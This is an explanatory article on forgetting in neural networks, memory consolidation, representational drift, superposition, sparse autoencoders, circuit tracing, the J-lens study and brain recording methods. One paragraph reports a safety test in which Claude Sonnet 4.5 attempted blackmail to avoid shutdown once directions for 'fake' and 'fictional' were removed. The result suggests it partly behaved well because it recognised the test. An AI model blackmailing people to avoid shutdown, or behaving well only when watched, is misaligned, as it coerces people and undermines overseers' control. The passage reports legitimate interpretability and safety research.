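Suppose the memory of capitals already returns the right answers for France and Italy, and then trains on Spain alone until Spain's answer is exact. At first Spain returns $(1,0)$ instead of Madrid's pattern, $(-1,1)$, so training has to add $(-2,1)$. France's key overlaps Spain's by 0.5, so France's answer moves by half as much, from $(1,1)$ to $(0,1.5)$. That pattern matches Paris and Madrid equally well, so the network's output no longer identifies the capital of France.

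This kind of forgetting comes from the order of training, not from a lack of capacity. The same eight weights can be set to return all three countries' capitals exactly, and training would have approached that setting if it had cycled repeatedly through the countries.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration in 1989 that training a network on new material can erase what it learned before. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 6 and 6 + 1, until it got all of them right. They then trained it only on the sums that involve a two. After a single pass through the new sums, the network was failing on the old ones. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. Another experiment was modeled on a study in which people learned a list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same cues with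 different words. People still recalled about half of the first list, while the network forgot nearly all of it.

The usual remedy is to keep mixing old examples into the new training, which engineers call replay or rehearsal. Lin and colleagues object that this gets more expensive as a model's history grows. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the new error:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

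Here $F_i$ estimates how much performance on the old material depends on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their earlier values and lets weights that matter little for the old material change freely.

### Updating a few hundred slots

Lin and colleagues tried to avoid the shared weights. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced the middle MLP layer with a memory layer of the kind that Berges and colleagues had scaled up. The memory layer has a million slots, and each of its four heads reads only 32 of them for each token.

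That alone didn't prevent forgetting. When the researchers trained every slot that a new fact used, the model still lost old knowledge, apparently because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. So they scored each slot $i$ by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the current batch of text reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $b(i)$ is the number of these that read it. They used 1,000 background batches of ordinary training text. A slot that appears in all of them gets a score of zero, however often the new fact uses it, while a slot that appears in nine gets its share of the reads multiplied by 4.6. The program then updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model alone.

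The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each in many paraphrases, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated questions. Its score on that test fell by 89 per cent after training on all the weights and by 71 per cent with LoRA, the usual kind of adapter. With the sparse method, the score fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. When the researchers chose the same number of slots based only on how often the model read them while processing the new text, it learned about as much but forgot more. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on which weights an update changes, not just how many.

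The size of the gap is less certain. The memory model knew more to begin with, and the researchers used a different optimiser for it, though they report that it also forgot less when all methods used the same one. The other methods also learned much better from varied documents than from single repeated facts, so 89 per cent is close to a worst case. With varied documents, all three methods reached the same score on the new material, and the sparse method still forgot least. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had been trained without them. It also reports minimal forgetting, while training all the weights badly damaged performance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Both studies cover short streams of facts, not years of learning from users.

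### Fast and slow learning in the brain

People learn new facts every day without losing the old ones in this way. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain manages this with two "complementary learning systems". The hippocampus stores a new event quickly, using sparse patterns that overlap little with others. The cortex changes slowly, in small steps, which lets it learn what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus reactivates recent memories in between older ones, so the cortex trains on a mixture of both.

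The theory that the hippocampus exists partly so that the cortex can learn slowly is based on artificial networks that forget. In one simulation, a network had learned facts about plants and animals, including that birds can fly. The researchers then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned fast, but its knowledge of other animals got worse. When they mixed facts about the penguin with facts about animals it already knew, it learned more slowly and kept its earlier knowledge.

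Experiments support several parts of the theory. Replay often occurs during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast oscillation in the hippocampus. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* describes work in which a computer detected ripples in sleeping rodents and disrupted them as they occurred. Cells then reactivated in a less coordinated way, and the animals' spatial memory was much worse. In people with electrodes in the hippocampus, the strength and precision of replay predicted how well they remembered the next day.

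Disrupting ripples does not necessarily disrupt all replay, however. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that replay in rats can occur without a ripple. Ripples accompanied only replays that passed through certain parts of the enclosure, regardless of where the rat was. The researchers propose that ripples mark replays connected with something new or recently learned. If so, the sleep experiments may have removed the replays that matter most for learning and spared many others.

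The retrosplenial cortex, a region used in navigation, has cells that respond to an animal's position. According to *Place field dynamics in retrosplenial cortex compared to hippocampus* (Navratilova, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), most of these cells need an intact hippocampus to develop their responses but keep them if the hippocampus is damaged later. The theory predicts this for a cortex that learns from the hippocampus. But when mice entered a new virtual track, the cortical cells developed their responses about as fast as cells in CA1, part of the hippocampus. The cortex evidently doesn't always learn slowly, at least in a region so closely connected to the hippocampus.

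### Shared cells in CA1

If one group of cells takes part in both new learning and the transfer of older information, new activity might disturb the older information. *Subspace communication in the hippocampal-retrosplenial axis*, published online in *Nature* in May 2026, suggests how a brain could limit this disturbance. Joaquín Gonzalez, Mihály Vöröslakos and co-workers at NYU recorded hundreds of cells at once in the hippocampus and the retrosplenial cortex. According to NYU Langone Health's *Findings May Offer Blueprint for Smarter, More Flexible AI Systems* (2026), six mice ran back and forth on a track for water and also slept during some recordings.

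The team looked for weighted sums of activity, one in each of two regions, that rose and fell together after accounting for the influence of a third region. Each pair of sums describes a channel between the two regions. CA1 had one set of sums that followed activity in CA3, which sends it input, and another that followed activity in the retrosplenial cortex. About one in four CA1 cells contributed to both sets.

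An example with two cells shows how this can work. Let their firing rates be $a$ and $b$, and suppose that input from CA3 changes the sum $a + b$ while the cortex responds to the difference $a - b$. If new input raises both rates by five spikes a second, the sum rises by ten and the difference stays the same. The cortex's response therefore doesn't change, even though it depends on both cells.

During sleep after the task, reactivation of the CA3 channel correlated with replay, but reactivation of the cortical channel did not. The researchers interpret this as a balance in which the input side adapts to experience while the output side stays steady. The evidence is correlations between recorded cells, so it can't establish that this arrangement protects any memory. György Buzsáki, a senior researcher on the study, thinks the arrangement could inspire AI systems that learn without overwriting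 what they know. Researchers would still need to work out how to train a network so that its channels stay separate.

Learning can also change communication in the other direction. In *A cortical–hippocampal communication undergoes rebalancing after new learning*, Hall and Wang (2026) found that after mice learned something new, communication during ripples reorganised between CA1 and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain.

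### Representational drift

Cells can also change what they respond to when an animal seems to be learning nothing. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (*Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, 2017) followed the same cells in five mice for about a month. The cells were in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to turn what an animal sees into a movement. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which white or black walls showed them which way to turn, and they rarely made mistakes. Switching this area off in other mice cut their success rate from about 85 per cent to little better than chance.

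On a given day, 29 per cent of the active cells carried information about the type of trial. Only about 2 per cent of these did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. The researchers also modelled each cell's activity from the mouse's position, its running, the cue and the reward, and tested whether the model for one day worked on others. About 7 per cent of cells kept a consistent relationship to these variables over 10 to 20 days. This gradual change during stable behaviour is called representational drift.

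An even larger change occurs in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) recorded 379 cells in six mice over 32 days. The strength of the cells' responses to a set of odours on one day explained 52 per cent of the variation in response strength eight days later, but only 8 per cent after 32 days. A decoder that used activity from the first fifth of a second after a sniff identified 74 per cent of odours on the day it was trained and 33 per cent after 32 days, with 25 per cent expected by chance.

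Frequent exposure to an odour slowed the drift in its representation, but the odour's importance to the animal did not. When mice smelled an odour every day, its activity pattern rotated by about 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. The rate returned to about 1 degree a day once the daily exposure stopped. Mice that learned to associate an odour with a shock kept fleeing from it, but its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours.

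Schoonover and colleagues give good evidence that the drift they measured did not come from losing track of cells and comparing different ones. The shape of each cell's recorded spikes hardly changed. Responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours also drifted at different rates in the same cells during the same sessions, whereas a tracking error would have affected both equally.

### How behaviour can stay the same

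A fixed readout can stay accurate despite considerable drift if few cells reverse their preference. In the maze experiment, many cells gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, but only about 5 per cent switched to the opposite one. Suppose a readout adds up the signals from 100 cells, each of which contributes one unit towards the correct choice of left or right. Some weeks later, 60 cells have stopped responding to the cue, 5 have reversed and 35 are unchanged, so the total has fallen from 100 to 30. If random variation in the total has a standard deviation of 20, the readout is still correct 93 per cent of the time.

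Driscoll and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. A decoder fitted on one day stayed above chance on later days, and it did better with more cells. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most random changes are nearly at right angles to the one direction the readout uses, so they barely affect it. But a choice between two options is easy to decode, and the researchers think more accurate reading over weeks would probably need a readout that changes with the cells. Since little changes from one day to the next, small corrections during normal practice might be enough to keep the readout accurate.

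That explanation works less well for smell, where the decoder fell almost to chance while mice still recognised an odour. Schoonover and colleagues tested whether the relations between odours stayed the same as the cells changed, which would give later regions something constant to use. For the very different odours in their set, these relations changed too. The team raises the possibility that the piriform cortex doesn't determine the identity of an odour. The mice might rely on another route from the olfactory bulb, the stage before the piriform cortex. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses in the bulb over months.

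### What researchers dispute about drift

The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* asked eight scientists about the apparent conflict between drift and engrams. All of them accepted that drift is real, but they disagreed about its function. It may be a by-product of the constant replacement of proteins and synapses, or it may be useful because memories need updating. In the maze experiment, cells that had recently responded to familiar cues were more likely than others to start responding to a new cue, and learning the new cue didn't speed up day-to-day drift. These results fit the idea that drift makes room for new learning, though the test used only two mice.

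The physical cause of drift is also uncertain. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) simulated the piriform cortex and repeatedly multiplied each synaptic strength by a random factor. This reproduced both the measured drift and the observed mixture of many weak synapses and a few strong ones. Random synaptic change is therefore enough to produce drift, but fluctuations in how easily each cell fires might also produce it. Any explanation based on synapses also has to account for the survival of the place-cell map of a familiar place in mice that lost more than half their synapses during artificial hibernation.

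Drift is compatible with the engram experiments, because activity and storage can change separately. Light can trigger a memory even if some of the tagged cells no longer respond to the original place, provided the tagged cells still connect to enough of the cells that do. But a tag shows only which cells were active on one occasion, so drift is a good reason not to treat the tagged group as the memory's permanent location.

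None of this happens in a deployed language model. Its weights don't change between uses, so the same text produces the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A probe that works today will keep working on the same weights. If the developers train the model further, its activations can change, and researchers have to retest their old probes.

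## How networks represent information in their activations

A language model's activations are repeatable, but researchers still have to work out what they mean. One approach is to find out what each unit responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to image networks in which some units clearly detect curves. In large language models, however, units that match a single feature seem to be rare. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different features. One unit in an image network, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so an observer can't tell from a high activation which of these is present.

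### Features as directions

There is little reason to expect single numbers in a transformer's running vector to mean anything. If someone rotated every running vector in the same way and adjusted the weights that read and write them to match, the model would give the same answers, though the numbers in the vectors would be different. An MLP layer, however, applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately. This is some reason to expect features to line up with individual units, but it doesn't guarantee it.

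Many researchers therefore work with the linear hypothesis, according to which a network represents each feature as a direction. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is

$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots + x_nW_n$$

Early word vectors provided some of the first evidence for this hypothesis. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The hypothesis also fits how networks compute, since a unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and can detect a direction in one step. The feature that a direction represents can still be a complicated property of the input, such as whether a paragraph is sarcastic.

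Defining a feature precisely is harder. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define it as a property that would reliably have its own unit in a large enough network, though they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

### More features than dimensions

A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by using feature directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes some crosstalk between features. The keys of an associative memory can outnumber its dimensions in the same way.

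To find out when a network would accept this, Elhage and colleagues trained a very small one to squeeze $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $x_i$ is absent with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features.

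With five features and two dimensions, the features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When all the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

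In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.31$. The other pairs overlap by $\cos 144° = -0.81$. If the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, at full strength, then

$$W^\top Wx = (1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

ReLU removes the negative overlaps without changing the positive readings, which leaves false readings of 0.31 for the two neighbours. Negative constants can remove those too. If each direction has length 1.2 and every constant is −0.45, the output is $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, which is exactly right. However, weak features then come out too weak. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.28, and anything below 0.31 becomes 0.

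The arrangement fails when features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength. Their sum points exactly along feature 2, which lies between them, so the output is $(0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0)$, which wrongly shows feature 2 as active and features 1 and 3 as inactive.

Sparsity makes such collisions uncommon. If each of the five features is active 10 per cent of the time, exactly one is active in 33 per cent of inputs, and two or more are active in 8 per cent. If each is active half the time, two or more are active in 81 per cent. For inputs with one active feature, the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.03. If all five features were equally important, a network that represented two perfectly and ignored the other three would have an error of 0.20.

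Superposition pays only because of the ReLU. Without it, the error behaves roughly like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, while the right-hand sum counts every overlap as a cost, whether positive or negative. The best such a network can do is to represent the $m$ most important features and drop the rest.

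The later paper *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features in the toy model equally important. It distinguishes partial representation, where the network drops some features even though others already overlap, from full representation, where it keeps them all. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also uses the toy model, to test a method for decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations.

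These experiments show that training can produce superposition, and offer a good explanation of why single units respond to unrelated things. They provide much less evidence about how features are arranged in a large model. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise, and suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to the toy model.

### Sparse autoencoders

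If only a few features are active at once, it may be possible to recover their directions from recorded activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this. It turns a running vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_eh + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_df + b_d$$

The matrix $W_e$ belongs to the encoder and $W_d$ to the decoder. Training minimises

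$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other term penalises activity in $f$, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with few active features. Researchers also have to control the length of the decoder's columns, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making $f$ smaller and the columns longer. (Models of the visual cortex had used the same principle of sparse coding since the 1990s.)

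After training, column $d_i$ of $W_d$ gives the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ gives its strength on a particular input. The features come without labels. Researchers look at the texts on which $f_i$ is highest and propose a description, often with help from another language model. To test the description, they steer the model by adding the direction to its running vector,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_i$$

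and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

The pentagon illustrates a weakness of the method. When features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength, their sum equals feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. The correct description has a penalty of 2 and the wrong one has a penalty of 0.62, so training favours the wrong one. Such exact coincidences are less likely in thousands of dimensions, but the penalty still favours descriptions with a lower total strength, whether or not they are correct.

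In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the method could find directions in a commercial model that matched recognizable concepts and affected its output, though about two-thirds of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active.

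### Missing, split and absorbed features

An autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out part of each activation, and the model predicts text less well without it. In 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

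The list of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. In a small transformer, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger autoencoder, it split into three more specific features. Neither list is obviously correct. Chanin and colleagues described a more troublesome effect called absorption. A feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" already included the information about its first letter. Someone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the S.

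In 2025 Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights could produce features that scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained transformers. The inputs that activate a feature most strongly can therefore look coherent even when the network has learned nothing.

Other tests in 2025 compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 classification tasks, including versions with little data, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text. Probes that used autoencoder features did better on some tasks, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. A team at Google DeepMind found that an ordinary linear probe detected unfamiliar kinds of harmful request better than sparse-autoencoder probes did. In AxBench, a comparison of steering methods,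 prompting the model worked best, and autoencoder features did poorly.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these tests favour probes, because the tests start from a concept that researchers have already named and labelled. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Arad and colleagues report that steering improves two- to threefold when researchers choose features by their effect on the output rather than by the texts that activate them, which makes autoencoders competitive with methods that use labels.

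Both replies are reasonable, but they imply substantial limits on what autoencoders can show. An autoencoder suggests candidate features, and researchers still need interventions to find out what each one does. Absorption also hinders discovery because it makes a newly found feature easy to misdescribe.

### Circular codes

Some representations need more than one direction. In 2024 Engels and colleagues grouped related autoencoder features and found that language models place the days of the week around a circle. In an idealised version, day $k$ has the coordinates

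$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big)$$

With the days of the week arranged in a circle, moving two days ahead is a rotation by about 103°, and Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. No single direction could represent this, because the two ends of a line don't meet. The researchers also changed an activation's position on the circle while models answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the answers changed to match. An autoencoder that gives each day its own feature would miss the order of the days, which the calculation uses.

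### Tracing a circuit

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, is meant to explain how a model gets from one active feature to the next on a single prompt, which a list of the active features doesn't do. The researchers train a replacement for the MLP layers that computes the layers' output from sparse features. They then hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple sum, and draw a graph of the largest effects. Causal tracing, by contrast, restores whole vectors without dividing them into features.

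The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capital cities. Together, the Texas and capital-city features activate features that promote "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributes. To check the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

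The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Even when a graph gives insight, they say, it captures only a fraction of the computation. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular positions, because it takes their attention patterns as given. A graph may miss other mechanisms that produce the same answer, since Hochman and colleagues found several routes to the same fact.

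### Words a model is ready to say

A circuit graph applies to one prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that dispose Anthropic's Claude models to say a particular word across many contexts. They calculated how a small change in the running vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final vector there and at every later position $t'$. They then averaged over positions and 1,000 samples of text:

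$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a score for every token by multiplying a running vector by $J_\ell$, rescaling the result and applying the model's output matrix. It associates each token with a direction at each layer. The averaging used to compute $J_\ell$ removes effects that occur in only one context.

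In the middle layers, the lens often shows steps that don't appear in the model's output. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". When it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively deeper layers.

The tuned lens, an older method, shows why accuracy is a poor test of a probe. It fits a linear map at each layer so that its readout matches the model's eventual prediction. It predicts the output better than the J-lens at every layer but finds intermediate steps less often. On a question that required identifying Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from early on and ranked "Mars" lower. Removing or swapping its directions also changed the model's answers less. The tuned lens had learned to predict the answer from anything that correlated with it.

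To test what the J-lens directions do, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. They put the two directions in a matrix $V$, measured how much of each the running vector contained, and swapped the amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers in $c$. The rest of the vector stays the same. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

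To change the answer, the researchers had to swap the intermediate concept earlier in the network than when they swapped the answers directly, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap works simply because the "spider" direction contains some of "8". The model also uses the same direction to answer different questions. After a swap from France to China, it gave China's capital, language and continent. Swaps of this kind worked in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most of the failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens.

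### A small part of the activation

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built from a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. The limit is necessary because there are more tokens than dimensions, so all the directions together could build almost any vector. The J-space part of the activations accounts for at most a tenth of their variation. The researchers
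split their vectors for individual concepts into a J-space part, which made up 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept in the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5 per cent. A probe could easily read a concept from the remainder, although the remainder hardly affects the model's answers about it.

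Even a J-lens direction may be present without being used. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both cases.

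In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell almost to zero, while the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps.

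Directions of this kind can also affect how a model behaves in a safety test. In one invented scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and it did so in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, but evidently not the main one, since it still declined in 93 per cent of runs.

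The researchers selected these directions for their effect on the model's words, so it isn't surprising that the directions control what the model reports. Their effects on unspoken reasoning are stronger evidence that the study found something new. The lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, and it lists concepts without showing how they are related. Its readout is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and it is unclear whether the model has nothing reportable there or the lens can't read what is there. According to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

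### The comparison with a global workspace

The study's title refers to a theory that Bernard Baars proposed for the brain and that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space serves several of the same functions, since the model can report its contents, reason with them and use them for many tasks. They also found that MLP layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, as one might expect if many parts of the network read this format. They don't claim that a transformer has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

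Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark in their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They believe that to be conscious of something is simply for it to enter the workspace, so for them the result bears directly on machine consciousness. Anyone who rejects that view can accept all the experiments without drawing the same conclusion. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the study doesn't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

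Dehaene and Naccache also describe several differences from the brain. In people, a stimulus that reaches awareness sets off, after about a quarter of a second, a sudden, widespread surge of activity that they call ignition, while a weaker stimulus fades. In their first draft, they objected that the study had shown nothing similar. In a later experiment, Gurnee and colleagues blended the starting vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it was close to the activation for one country or the other. This resembles ignition, which is also all-or-none, though it is less clear whether concepts compete for entry as they are thought to in the brain.

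About 25 directions are active in the J-space, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The J-space therefore seems to hold more, but many of its active directions belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, the lens also showed animals that had not yet appeared in the list.

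Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long fibres, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. The brain's workspace also keeps its contents active through loops between regions. A transformer passes each token through its layers once and can reason further only by writing more tokens. But because it has a key-value cache, it doesn't need to keep earlier contents active the way the brain's workspace does.

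## What brain recordings show about neural representation

No instrument records every cell of a living mammalian brain, so the codes that neuroscientists have found depend partly on which instruments they used.

### What one MRI voxel contains

Functional MRI measures nerve activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygenation. Active tissue receives extra oxygen-rich blood, which slightly changes the local magnetic field, and the scanner records this change in each voxel. According to *The Brain from Within*, the change in oxygenation takes three to six seconds, while a neuron fires within milliseconds.

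*Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) describes a public set of recordings of people listening to stories, with one image every two seconds and voxels 2.6 millimetres on each side. Such a voxel has a volume of 17.6 cubic millimetres. To estimate how many cells it contains, we can use a piece of human cortex that Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped with an electron microscope. They counted 16,087 neurons and about 150 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres, so a voxel of solid cortex would contain about

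$$\frac{17.6}{1.05}\times 16{,}087 \approx 270{,}000 \text{ neurons}, \qquad \frac{17.6}{1.05}\times 1.5\times10^{8} \approx 2.5\times10^{9} \text{ synapses}$$

These totals may be too low. The tissue came from one patient with epilepsy, and its neuron density was about a third lower than earlier estimates from light microscopy. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives averages of 40,000 neurons and 300 million synapses per cubic millimetre. At those densities, the voxel would contain 700,000 neurons and 5.3 billion synapses. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* gives a far higher density of one to two million neurons and other cells per cubic millimetre, but that is hard to reconcile with the 57,000 cells of all kinds in the mapped sample.

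For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B represents each position in a text with a running vector of 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers, or 131,072 numbers in total. If researchers could record the model only by averaging 270,000 numbers at a time, all 131,072 would fill less than half of one voxel.

The average is also hard to interpret. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, explains that the signal may not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and that it can't easily separate the processing of a particular stimulus from general effects such as arousal. In some experiments, the blood response was as strong as ever even though the cells had stopped spiking. The signal seems to track a region's input and internal processing more closely than its output, so the cells in an active voxel aren't necessarily sending more spikes to the rest of the brain.

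### Electrical signals and single cells

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. Both pick up currents from large numbers of cells that are active together, and both follow changes from one millisecond to the next, but they locate activity poorly. *Comparative Study of SVM Methods Combined with Voxel Selection* puts the spatial resolution of EEG at centimetres. If $x$ lists the currents at 10,000 places in the brain and $y$ lists the readings of 300 sensors, then $y = Lx$, where the matrix $L$ describes how each current affects each sensor. Many patterns $z$ satisfy $Lz = 0$, and adding any of them to $x$ leaves every reading the same. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions, for example that few places are active at once, to choose among the patterns of current that fit the readings.

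Non-invasive brain recordings can contain detailed information about words. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025), d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues used data from 723 people who read or listened to text. Their program could identify some words that were not in its training data. It did better with MEG than with EEG, and with reading than with listening.

Electrodes inside the brain give a much more local signal. In people, surgeons usually implant them to find the source of epileptic seizures, so medical needs determine which regions researchers can study. Logothetis distinguishes three signals from an electrode in the tissue: the spikes of single cells next to its tip, the combined spikes of cells within 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres, and slower voltage changes from activity within 0.5 to 3 millimetres. At the density of the mapped sample, the combined spikes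 would come from a sphere containing about 60 to 1,700 neurons, and the slower changes from one containing about 8,000 to 1.7 million. In *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, Pasley, David and colleagues (2012) used recordings from larger electrodes on the brain's surface to reconstruct the speech sounds that surgical patients were hearing.

Most recordings that distinguish many individual cells come from animals. A Neuropixels probe is a silicon needle less than a tenth of a millimetre wide. The first version has 960 recording sites and can read 384 at once. Each spike appears at several neighbouring sites, and software uses its shape and position to assign it to a cell. This step, called spike sorting, can combine spikes from two cells or split one cell's spikes into two groups. With several probes, researchers can record thousands of neurons.

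In calcium imaging, the animal's neurons contain a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike. A microscope can follow thousands of identified cells for weeks. But the glow outlasts the spike by tenths of a second or more, so researchers must estimate when the cell fired. Ordinary microscopes also reach less than a millimetre into the tissue.

| Method | What it measures | Neurons behind one reading | Time resolution | What researchers must infer |
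|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI, 2.6 mm voxel | Blood oxygenation | About 270,000 to 700,000 | Seconds | What kind of nerve activity caused the change |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Tens of thousands or more | Milliseconds | Where the currents are |
| MEG | Magnetic field outside the head | Tens of thousands or more | Milliseconds | Where the currents are |
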